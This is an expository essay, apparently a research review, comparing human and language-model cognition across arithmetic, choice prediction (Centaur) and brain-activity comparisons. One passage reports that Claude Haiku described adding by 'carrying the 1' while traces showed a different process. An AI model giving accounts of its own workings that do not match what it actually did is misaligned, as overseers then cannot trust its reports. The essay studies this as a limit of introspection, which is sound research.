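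Research in 2026 has not settled this. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports the dials: its researchers found them in Llama using ordinary addition, then used them to change the model's answers to questions about cycles. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ in what they can do with those representations. In models that learned only addition, with each number as a single token, training could lead to several strategies. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

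Transformers can also learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained on multiplication in a suitable format, that represents the carried number explicitly. According to the paper, this doesn't conflict with the earlier results, because the text that large language models learn from never forced them to carry systematically. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds traces of the carry even in large language models, when they add several numbers. How a model divides up text may matter too. GPT-J and the Llama models receive 36 as a single token, so they have no separate 3 and 6 to put in columns.

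### How people add

People solve even simple sums in several ways. To add 5 + 7, someone may remember that the answer is 12 (retrieval), count up from one of the numbers, or break the sum into easier ones, such as 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12 (decomposition). *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* uses this example to explain that the strategies differ in difficulty because only counting and decomposition require people to hold a partial result in mind.

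Psychologists have inferred people's strategies from how long they take to solve a problem. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that the time first graders take to add two numbers depends mainly on the smaller one. According to *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, each extra unit added about 410 milliseconds. This suggested that children start from the larger number and count up, so that for 3 + 6 they think "6, 7, 8, 9". In adults each unit added only about 20 milliseconds, which seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults retrieve the answer from memory.

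The counting model was wrong, although it fitted children's times very well for 15 years. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) asked children after each sum what they had done. They reported five strategies, and said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36 per cent of the sums. The size of the smaller number explained 86 per cent of the variation in their times on those sums, but never as much as 40 per cent on the others. Averaged over all the sums, the times had looked as if they came from a single strategy, but most children used that strategy only some of the time.

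For adults, the main dispute is about very small sums such as 3 + 2. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue that adults may still be counting, but so quickly and automatically that they seem to remember the answer. Other psychologists think the evidence better fits the traditional explanation, that adults retrieve the answer from memory. When the answer is above ten, adults often break the sum into steps. *Decade effects in mental addition* gives the example of 6 + 7, which many people solve by going from 6 to 10 and then adding the remaining 3.

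Sums of two-digit numbers allow even more variety. Lemaire and Arnaud identified nine strategies in adults. For 36 + 59, these include adding the columns, adding 30 and 50 before adding 6 and 9, and adding 60 to 36 before taking away 1. Psychologists in France later gave 96 such sums to each of 66 children and asked how they had solved each one. Third graders added the columns 83 per cent of the time. Fifth graders did so only 46 per cent of the time, and on another 31 per cent of the sums they rounded both numbers down to the nearest ten and added the units separately. The school method therefore describes people in general poorly, and it seems to describe children less well as they gain experience.

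*Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of research on people's eye movements during arithmetic, reports that people take longer over sums that require a carry, such as 47 + 28. The exact total of the units matters too. *Categorical and continuous* gives the example of 24 + 37 and 17 + 39. Both require a carry and have similar answers, but people find the second harder because its units add up to 16 instead of 11.

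People also seem to estimate the size of a sum. When they are asked whether an answer is right, they reject a wrong one faster if it is far from the correct one. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer do exact arithmetic. He would accept that 2 + 2 = 5, but he rejected 2 + 2 = 9. This suggests that people can estimate a sum without being able to calculate it. People also tend to reject an answer faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. Psychologists disagree about why, but the effect resembles reading the dial with two marks. These experiments all test how people check an answer, so they don't show that people normally produce one by combining an estimate with a last digit.

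### Comparing the two procedures

Haiku's traced method differs from the school method. A pupil works from right to left and needs the result from the units to finish the tens. Haiku's two paths run in parallel, and one estimates the sum without first needing its last digit. The methods share a step, since Haiku and most pupils have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

A practised adult's method is closer to Haiku's. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 − 1 also begins by treating 59 as roughly 60. But that person then subtracts exactly the 1 they added, while Haiku uses the last digit to choose among the numbers near its estimate. An adult who recalls that 6 + 9 = 15, rather than working it out through ten, is also doing something like Haiku's lookup feature.

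The carrying results are more useful for deciding between these possibilities. People take longer and make more mistakes when the units add up to more than nine, even when the answers are about the same size. This should make little difference if people estimated the sum and found its last digit separately, as Haiku does. The results are therefore good evidence that people often don't use Haiku's method, although they can't rule out that some people sometimes do.

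A transformer does the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so we can't look for the same delay in Haiku, but we can look at its errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding longer numbers. Most of their mistakes were of two kinds. Either the model shifted one of the numbers so that its digits were in the wrong columns, or it carried when the digits in a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when they added up to 10. Together these made up 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

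The borderline errors were roughly what we would expect if a model had a fixed chance p of getting each borderline carry wrong. The chance of getting all n borderline carries in a sum right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 per cent, the model will get a sum with ten of them right only about 60 per cent of the time.

One possible reason is that language models write an answer's first digit before they have worked through the columns to its right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that they guess each carry by looking only one digit ahead. For 147 + 255, a model choosing the hundreds digit this way would use 4 + 5 = 9 but miss the carry from 7 + 5 that raises it to 10. But looking one digit ahead should be enough when the next two digits add up to 10 by themselves, so this limit wouldn't explain errors in those sums. A rough estimate would explain both kinds of error, because a total of "about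 10" could be either 9 or 10.

People seem to have a different pattern of difficulty, since they have more trouble when the units digits add up to 16 than when they add up to 11. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments used sums of different lengths and the models were not the ones whose workings researchers had traced. A fair test would give people and a model the same two-digit sums, allow the people little time, and compare how often each gets borderline carries wrong.

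We can learn very little from some similarities. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied did worse on larger numbers, as people do. But nearly any procedure could produce this result, and large numbers are also rarer in the text that models learn from.

We can make these comparisons without a complete theory of thought. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* states that how the brain does elementary arithmetic "remains largely unknown". Psychologists can still measure whether a carry slows people down, and that is enough to count against some explanations of how they add. But we lack comparable data from people and models on the same sums, and we need a better idea of how often practised adults use each strategy.

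### Does the model know how it adds?

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same features active as before. Haiku had estimated the sum and worked out its last digit, without carrying a 1.

They attribute the mismatch to how Haiku learned each ability. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Training did not require the explanation to match the method. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that language models have no access to the processes that generate their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection.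 It adds that the same model can explain the same answer differently from one run to the next.

People also give false explanations of their own judgements, so Haiku's false explanation doesn't by itself show that it thinks differently from a person. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

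Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give one that seems plausible based on their beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson noted that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants. This is similar to the account of Haiku's explanation, except that people draw on common beliefs about causes instead of training text.

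*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about describing a model's internal activity in words, discusses a more dramatic example, in which Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

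The main criticism of Nisbett and Wilson is that they generalized too far from questions that people were badly placed to answer. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to if asked during the task or immediately afterwards. A person doing a sum, for example, may be aware of thinking "36 plus 60". The shoppers probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so when asked why they had chosen a pair, they had nothing to report and were likely to guess.

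Smith and Miller had raised a different problem in 1978. Nisbett and Wilson often showed that something had influenced a group, then faulted individuals for denying that it had influenced them. In one experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, word pairs like this raised the share of people who gave the expected answer from about 10 to 20 per cent. That suggests about half of the people who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and were right to say that the words had made no difference.

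Siegler's results support Ericsson and Simon, since the children reported their strategies right after each sum and their solution times were largely consistent with what they said. But in a later experiment, some four- and five-year-olds said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

When Anthropic announced its research on Haiku, it rightly suggested that we can learn only so much by talking to a model, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. But Siegler's example shows that reports can still be useful when researchers can check them independently. He checked children's reports using solution times and sounds. Researchers can check a model's report against a trace of its features, and change those features to see whether the report changes with them.

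*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a standard for such checks. A model's report counts as introspection only if the internal state or process it describes helped to cause the report. On the evidence so far, Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 fails this standard, because there was apparently no carry to cause it. But the paper discusses a model that reasoned to a conclusion about its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks the next token. The paper counts this as introspection in a modest sense, because the temperature affected the evidence the model reasoned from.

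## Centaur: predicting human choices without explaining them

The research on addition compared people with transformers on one small task, whereas Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will choose in a wide range of psychology experiments. Its designers did not build in a theory of how people choose, so it is a good test of how well a model can predict choices without one.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights Meta had made public. They collected the results of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text contains the instructions, a description of the first tree, the key the participant pressed and the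 number of points that followed, then the same details for the next tree.

They trained Llama further on this text but penalised only its errors in predicting the participants' choices, so the model learned to predict people rather than instructions. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

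### How well Centaur predicts

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, it receives the whole session so far, including the person's earlier choices, and assigns a probability to each possible next choice. The score is the same penalty that developers use to train language models. Centaur averaged 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58 and existing cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the choice the person actually made.

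A cognitive model is a set of equations that psychologists wrote for one kind of task. A typical one keeps an estimate of each option's value and, after each reward, moves the estimate part of the way towards that reward. If the estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the model moves the estimate a fifth of the way, the new estimate is 0.6. Such a model is also a hypothesis about the mechanism, namely that people store and update something like these values. Among the experiments for which the researchers had a cognitive model, Centaur predicted better in all but one. But they fitted each cognitive model with a single set of constants for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately.

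Binz and colleagues also tried Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, extending a familiar task with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
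| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The cognitive model in the second row used constants from the two-option task, which may partly explain its poor score. Still, Centaur evidently learned something that carries over to new experiments.

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, but they describe turning it into a unified theory as the next step. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) still takes the published argument to treat similar behaviour as a sign that the model works internally like the human mind.

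In the paper's most useful example for our question, Centaur helped to improve a hypothesis. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, for an explanation of the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula predicted badly. In all of these, people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, and the new formula fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

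The researchers didn't need to know how Centaur works, or how thoughts form, to do this. The new formula is simple enough for a person to understand and test. It needs testing because the researchers revised it after seeing which choices the old one got wrong.

### Removing the task

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on superficial patterns in the text. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and changed the text in three ways.

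When they removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the keys that people had pressed, leaving little more than a string of letters, it still beat them on two. Finally, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever the rest of the text contained. A model that obeyed would have predicted people badly, but Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. (SciTechDaily's press account gives the order as "Please choose option A", which is not the wording in the paper.)

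Centaur did best with the intact text on every task, and each difference was statistically significant, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding had removed. They accept this, but suggest the intact text may have helped because it resembled the training text. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions.

I think the order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The text after the order still showed a participant who often pressed other keys. Someone predicting that participant's choices would soon notice that the order had no effect and ignore it. Liu and Ding's test assumes that Centaur should obey the instructions, but Binz and colleagues trained it to predict what people do. A fairer test would use only the first choice, before the participant has contradicted the order.

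The string of letters is more revealing, because it contains nothing about trees or points. Suppose that a person presses the same key as last time on 80 per cent of occasions. A program that knows only this, and always gives a repeat a probability of 0.8, will have an average penalty of

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50.

Guessing between two keys gives 0.69. The program has learned a fact about the person, but not why the person chose either key. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such links between one choice and the next. Centaur could beat cognitive models without any information about the task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models without the earlier choices.

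Liu and Ding describe the problem as possible overfitting, which normally means learning accidental details of the training examples. Overfitting can't fully explain it, because Centaur also predicted choices by new people and in new experiments. As Ding put it better to Live Science, a good test score won't reveal shortcuts that work on both the training and test examples. Predicting that people will repeat keys would be one such shortcut, since people in a new experiment are likely to have the same habit.

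### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

Namazova and colleagues asked what Centaur does when it has no human choices to follow. In one of their tasks, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the chances swap without warning after 50 choices. Suppose someone plays the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first one, but a player who followed it would never switch machines.

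When Centaur played by adding its own choices to the text instead of a person's, it switched only weakly on average after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Ordinary Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but better at switching. The choices both models had to match in this task came from a standard learning formula rather than from people, so this is only indirect evidence about how humanlike their play was.

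A second task used human data. Players are told whether they have one or six free choices left. With six left, people are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn. Psychologists designed the game to reveal this difference. Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur on the game and reported that it scored about as well as people (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its play did not depend on the number of remaining choices in the way people's does. Both results could be correct, because the two teams used different measures and a model can match people's overall score without responding to the number of remaining choices as they do.

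On a third task, which was not in Centaur's training data, players had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur made far more mistakes than people did, and a model written for the task predicted people's choices better. Namazova and colleagues thank Marcel Binz, the lead researcher on Centaur, for his feedback, though he may not accept their conclusions.

Orr and colleagues object more generally that the same training would work on data no person could produce, such as data showing better memory for long lists than for short ones, which established theories of human memory rule out. If a method can fit any regular pattern, we learn little from its success about what is special about people.

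This is a good objection to treating the training method as a theory, but the trained model makes predictions that could be false. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64 per cent accuracy and those of an artificial player with 35 per cent. The human participants also found the artificial player harder to predict. Centaur can therefore supply good hypotheses about regularities in human choices. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model behaves implausibly when researchers give it absurd instructions or make simple changes to an experiment. The paper adds that even a model without these faults would not explain human behaviour just by predicting it.

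### Two memory searches with the same timing

An example from the study of memory shows why a perfect prediction can leave the mechanism open. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise between one and six digits and then decide whether a test digit was among them. Their average time in milliseconds was close to

397 + 38n,

where n is the number of digits they had memorised. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, taking about 38 milliseconds for each. The times rose at the same rate whether the answer was yes or no, so he also concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, they would check only about half the list on average, and each extra digit would add about 19 milliseconds to a "yes".

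But people might instead compare all the digits at once, using a limited capacity that the comparisons have to share. Suppose that one comparison takes 38 milliseconds with the full capacity. With four digits, each comparison gets a quarter of the capacity and takes four times as long:

| Digits memorised | One at a time | All at once, sharing capacity | Predicted time for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
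| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms at full speed | 435 ms |
| 2 | 38 + 38 = 76 ms | 76 ms at half speed | 473 ms |
| 4 | 4 × 38 = 152 ms | 152 ms at quarter speed | 549 ms |
| 6 | 6 × 38 = 228 ms | 228 ms at one-sixth speed | 625 ms |

The two searches predict the same average for any number of digits, so collecting more averages can't help us choose between them. A language model that predicted every average correctly might use either search or something else. The psychologist James Townsend showed in the 1970s that different kinds of search often make the same predictions, and that some one-by-one searches have exact parallel equivalents.

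Other evidence can rule out particular versions. Suppose an experimenter could make one of four memorised digits harder to compare, so that the comparison needed another 10 milliseconds at full capacity. If people search one digit at a time, their answers should come 10 milliseconds later. If they compare all four at once and each comparison keeps a fixed quarter of the capacity, the delay should be 40 milliseconds. The test can't distinguish the two if comparisons that finish early pass their capacity to the slow one, because the delay is then 10 milliseconds again.

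Psychologists can also interrupt the search by telling people to answer at once. If people always search the list from the first item to the last, they should have information about the first item before the fourth. In 1989 Brian McElree and Barbara Dosher found with this method that people gained information about most items at about the same speed, and about the last item faster. That counts against a one-by-one search in a fixed order, although a search in random order is harder to exclude.

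John Anderson made a more general argument in 1978, during a dispute about mental images. Some psychologists thought people store an image as something like a picture, and others thought they store it as a set of statements. One piece of evidence for the picture view was that people take longer to recognise a shape the further it has been turned, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads. Anderson pointed out that behaviour depends on both how the mind stores information and what it does with it, so a theorist who changes the first can often change the second and still predict the same behaviour. For example, a program that stored statements about where each part of a shape is, and updated them in small steps, would also take longer for larger turns.

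Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not decide between pictures and descriptions, and that psychologists would need decisive evidence from the brain. Similarly, ordinary colour matches could not determine the sensitivity of each receptor. The theory that compensates may still be needlessly complicated or fail a new test, so Anderson's argument does not make all theories equally good. By the same argument, Centaur might store and process information quite differently from a person even if it predicted every choice in Psych-101 as well as anyone could.

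### Teaching people and transformers the same sequence

A 2023 post, *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. It argues that a system can predict a process well without working like that process. A programmer can often tell what a short program will print without tracing the thousands of machine instructions a computer would run. Likewise, the post argues, when a language model makes a mistake that a distracted person might make, the reason may be that the question is ambiguous or that the model and the person are about equally good at the task.

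One commenter thought the shared mistakes meant more than that, and suggested that language models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements. But a model trained on human writing could have picked up human mistakes from it, so the commenter proposed a test using a new sequence, produced by a fixed but complicated rule. A person would hear the sequence as sound, and an untrained transformer would receive it as tokens. After both had learned from the first part, researchers would check whether the same places in the rest surprised both.

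This is a good proposal because the transformer would have no human text to copy. As in the earlier probability example, that makes a match less likely if the processes differ. A match would still be possible, since some parts of a sequence may be hard for any learner. The most informative parts would be those where different ways of learning lead to different expectations. After 1, 2, 4, a learner who has noticed doubling expects 8, while one who has noticed that the gaps grow by one expects 7. If people and transformers repeatedly favoured the same continuation in cases like this, their agreement would be harder to explain as a coincidence.

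The post's author replied that such experiments "could definitely tell us something", but doubted that any comparison of errors would be convincing without an investigation of the mechanisms behind them. I think this standard is too high for deciding whether the evidence should change our minds at all. Siegler learned a lot about children's addition from how long they took and what they reported, without looking inside their brains. But the author is right that we should also look inside the transformer to find out whether the two systems carry out the same steps, since researchers can change a step there and see what happens.

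### How researchers make these comparisons now

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend starting with conditions on which rival theories disagree. A model can fit the data well on average and still fail in those conditions, as Centaur seems to have done in the slot-machine game. They also recommend comparing several models, including very simple ones. For example, comparing Centaur with a program that just repeats the last choice would show how much of Centaur's success needs a more complicated explanation.

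Shah and colleagues put particular weight on the linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects something a model does with something psychologists measure in people. Binz and colleagues needed one to predict how long people take to choose, because Centaur has no comparable delays. They assumed that people are slower when Centaur is less certain of the choice. On this assumption, a statistical model using Centaur's uncertainty explained 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 75 per cent using Llama's and 77 per cent using the cognitive models'. The fit is impressive, but it doesn't mean that Centaur hesitates. Shah and colleagues warn that a good fit under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another.

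They do give Centaur credit for its breadth. A model that fits many related experiments is less likely to have matched people by chance than one that fits a single experiment. Breadth helps less if the same shortcut works in many of the experiments, so it can't replace tests like Liu and Ding's.

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure imitation and thinking separately, using the papers of 217 AI researchers. They gave language models a researcher's earlier work and asked them to approach a new topic as that researcher would. Changing the topic makes it harder to succeed by copying particular methods. But the models' answers were still compared with the researcher's published writing, which is an edited product of thought, and another language model gave many of the scores. A high score would still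 show that a model had captured a regularity in how a person approaches problems.

It is also difficult to make sure that people and models face the same task. Orr and colleagues complain that nobody had given people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur received. Reading that a light has turned green is different from seeing it and having to press a button quickly. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating the human and model versions of each experiment from a single description. The team includes Eric Schulz, who worked on Centaur, and Younes Strittmatter, who worked on Namazova's critique of it.

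The researchers gave 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning to 50 language models and compared the models' average answers with people's using R², which is 1 when two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly. The best models reached 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on those with video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other, corrected for the smaller groups, gave 0.93 for text and 0.92 for video. To check that their versions of the experiments were sound, the researchers reran 15 of them with 521 new people. The new participants' answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model.

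Larger models generally matched people better, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and programming. The gap is fairly good evidence that current models don't reproduce human judgement across these tasks, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how people reach their judgements. Wu and colleagues don't include response times or games in which each choice affects what comes next, so their method can't yet be used to test Centaur on the slot machines or to distinguish kinds of memory search.

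## Comparing the insides of language models with human brains

Anderson concluded that psychologists would need evidence from the brain to choose between theories that predict the same behaviour. Researchers now look for similar evidence about language models. They record people's brain activity during a task and compare it with the numbers inside a model doing the same task in text form.

### How researchers predict brain activity from a model

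In a typical study, people read several hundred sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The researchers give a language model the same sentences and save the thousands of numbers that one of its layers produces for each. Using most of the sentences, they look for a weighted sum of these numbers that comes as close as possible to the activity at one place in the brain:

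predicted activity = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The x's are the model's numbers, and the researchers fit b and the w's separately for each place. They then use the formula to predict the brain's responses to the remaining sentences and calculate how well the predictions correlate with the recordings.

Because brain recordings are noisy, even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, for example from how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's, and divide the model's correlation by this ceiling. If the model reaches 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.30, its "brain score" is 0.8.

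In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in this way. The best transformers predicted nearly all the predictable activity in two of the three sets of recordings. Models better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, but models better at other language tasks did not. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system also works by prediction.

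The middle layers of a language model usually predict brain activity best, although the last layers are closest to the model's choice of the next word. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports that how well a layer predicts brain activity is strongly related to its intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the layer's activity. The paper concludes that models predict brain activity because models and brains both build abstract features out of words, whether or not the brain is trying to predict the next one.

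Both explanations depend on the scores reflecting something interesting about language, but a very simple feature can produce a high score. Suppose a brain region responds to sentences of 5, 8, 11 and 14 words with strengths of 12, 15, 24 and 27. Word count alone correlates with the response at 0.98. Any model whose numbers reveal sentence length will predict this region well, even if it processes meaning quite differently from a person or not at all.

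In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found that this was a serious problem in recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. Even untrained models, with random weights, had scored surprisingly well in 2021. Feghhi's team showed that on one popular set of recordings, these models predicted nothing beyond what could be predicted from a sentence's length and its position in the passage. For a trained model, those two features and the fixed meanings of individual words accounted for most of the score, and context added only a little.

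Feghhi's team also criticised the common practice of choosing test sentences at random. Brain signals drift slowly, so a person's responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. Most randomly chosen test sentences have neighbours among the sentences used to fit the formula. The team found that a feature encoding only which sentences were close together in time predicted the recordings better than language models did.

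Researchers can address both problems by testing on whole passages left out of the fitting, and by measuring how much the model adds to what simple features explain. For example, simple features might explain 20 per cent of the variation in brain activity, the model alone 22 per cent, and the two together 24 per cent. In that case the model adds only 4 percentage points.

Even a score that passes these checks shows only that a layer contains information related to the brain's activity, which the model might not use for the task. Guest and Martin pointed out the same gap between a correlation and a shared mechanism. Researchers can investigate it by switching off the parts of the model that resemble the brain.

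### Switching off the brain-like attention heads

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with human brains in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head has its own weights, so different heads can draw on different earlier positions in the text. In "Anna went to bed because she was tired", one head might link "she" to "Anna" while another links "tired" to "bed". Llama 3.1 70B, the first model they studied, has 5,120 heads.

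The task was to complete a pattern. If a sequence goes "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", the next word should be "risk", because the pattern is AAABAAAB. There were eight such patterns. The human data came from 25 adults recruited for *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025). They saw seven icons and chose the eighth from four options, while scalp electrodes recorded electrical activity (EEG) and a camera tracked their eyes. The models received words or symbols instead of icons, along with three solved examples, although ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) reported that people and models solved the same visual puzzle.

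Pinier and colleagues used the EEG signal from the front of the scalp in the 600 milliseconds after people's eyes settled on an icon. They averaged it to get one wave for each pattern, then calculated how different the waves were for each of the 28 pairs of patterns. They did the same with the output of each attention head. A head had a high brain score if its 28 differences ranked in much the same order as those from the EEG. For example, if people's waves were similar for ABBAABBA and ABCAABCA but very different for AAABAAAB, a brain-like head's outputs would also be similar for the first two patterns and very different for the third.

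To find out which heads the model needed, they scrambled the examples and the question so that the pattern disappeared. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The heads that helped most are called function-vector heads. Across all the heads in a model, this measure was almost unrelated to the brain score, with an average correlation of 0.017 in the 17 models they tested.

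They also removed many heads at once by setting their outputs to zero. Removing enough heads of any kind will damage a model, so they compared each result with the average of five random removals of the same size. If a model's accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent after random removal and to 20 per cent after removing function-vector heads, the extra loss would be 40 points. The table shows the largest extra loss for each kind of head, averaged over the 17 models.

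| Heads removed, strongest examples first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of all heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Heads that represent the pattern in the same way in English, German and symbols | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Heads most like the EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The 42.6 points therefore include only the loss in accuracy beyond what random damage caused. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing just 125 function-vector heads reduced accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

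Removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so they were of some use. But anyone who used the brain scores to find the parts that solve the puzzle would mostly have picked the wrong ones.

Many of the brain-like heads in Llama 3.1 70B belonged to one of two groups. What the researchers called repetition heads attended mainly to symbols that occurred more than once, while novelty heads attended to a symbol that occurred only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Across all 17 models, novelty heads tended to attend to the symbols that people looked at longest. Yet removing them harmed performance less, on average, than removing heads at random. After losing 800 novelty heads, Llama 3.1 70B still got 63.5 per cent of the puzzles right, while random removals of that size typically left it below 50 per cent.

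The match with where people looked was strong for five of the eight patterns and weak for the other three. This is hard to interpret, because in those five patterns the symbol that occurs only once is also the answer. People might look at it because it stands out or because they have worked out that they need it.

This experiment is good evidence against the common inference that if part of a model resembles brain activity, the model must use that part to do what the brain does. It doesn't show that models and people solve the puzzle differently. The experiment didn't disable any part of the participants' brains, so the EEG signal might not come from the processes people use to find the answer either. Pinier and colleagues accept that the signal could reflect looking, attention or the difficulty of the puzzle as well as reasoning. They also used only eight patterns and one kind of brain signal.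 Removing a part may also do little harm if other parts can take over its function, as the lesion studies of chips and small networks showed.

Other researchers have found a closer connection between resembling the brain and contributing to a model's performance. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues picked out units in language models using a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. Those units resembled the brain more than random units did, and the models performed worse without them. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because responding to language in general is different from matching one EEG signal during one puzzle.

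### Global workspace theory

Researchers can also compare models with a theory of how the brain works, rather than with brain recordings. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously on tasks such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to all of them. Someone who consciously sees a red light can therefore talk about it, remember it or brake in response.

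Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later suggested that neurons with long fibres, which are especially numerous at the front of the brain, might do this by amplifying one piece of information and spreading it widely. They predict that this happens suddenly, about a quarter of a second after a picture appears, and call it ignition. If the picture is too faint, the activity it causes soon dies out and the person reports seeing nothing. The workspace can hold very little at once, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing may miss something obvious.

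Workspace theory is still in dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment that supporters of this theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, had helped to design, after agreeing on what each theory predicted. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, because the contents of consciousness change then too, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. They could tell from activity at the front of the brain what category of thing people were seeing, as the theory predicted, but could tell little from it about some other details that people plainly saw. An important prediction of integrated information theory also failed.

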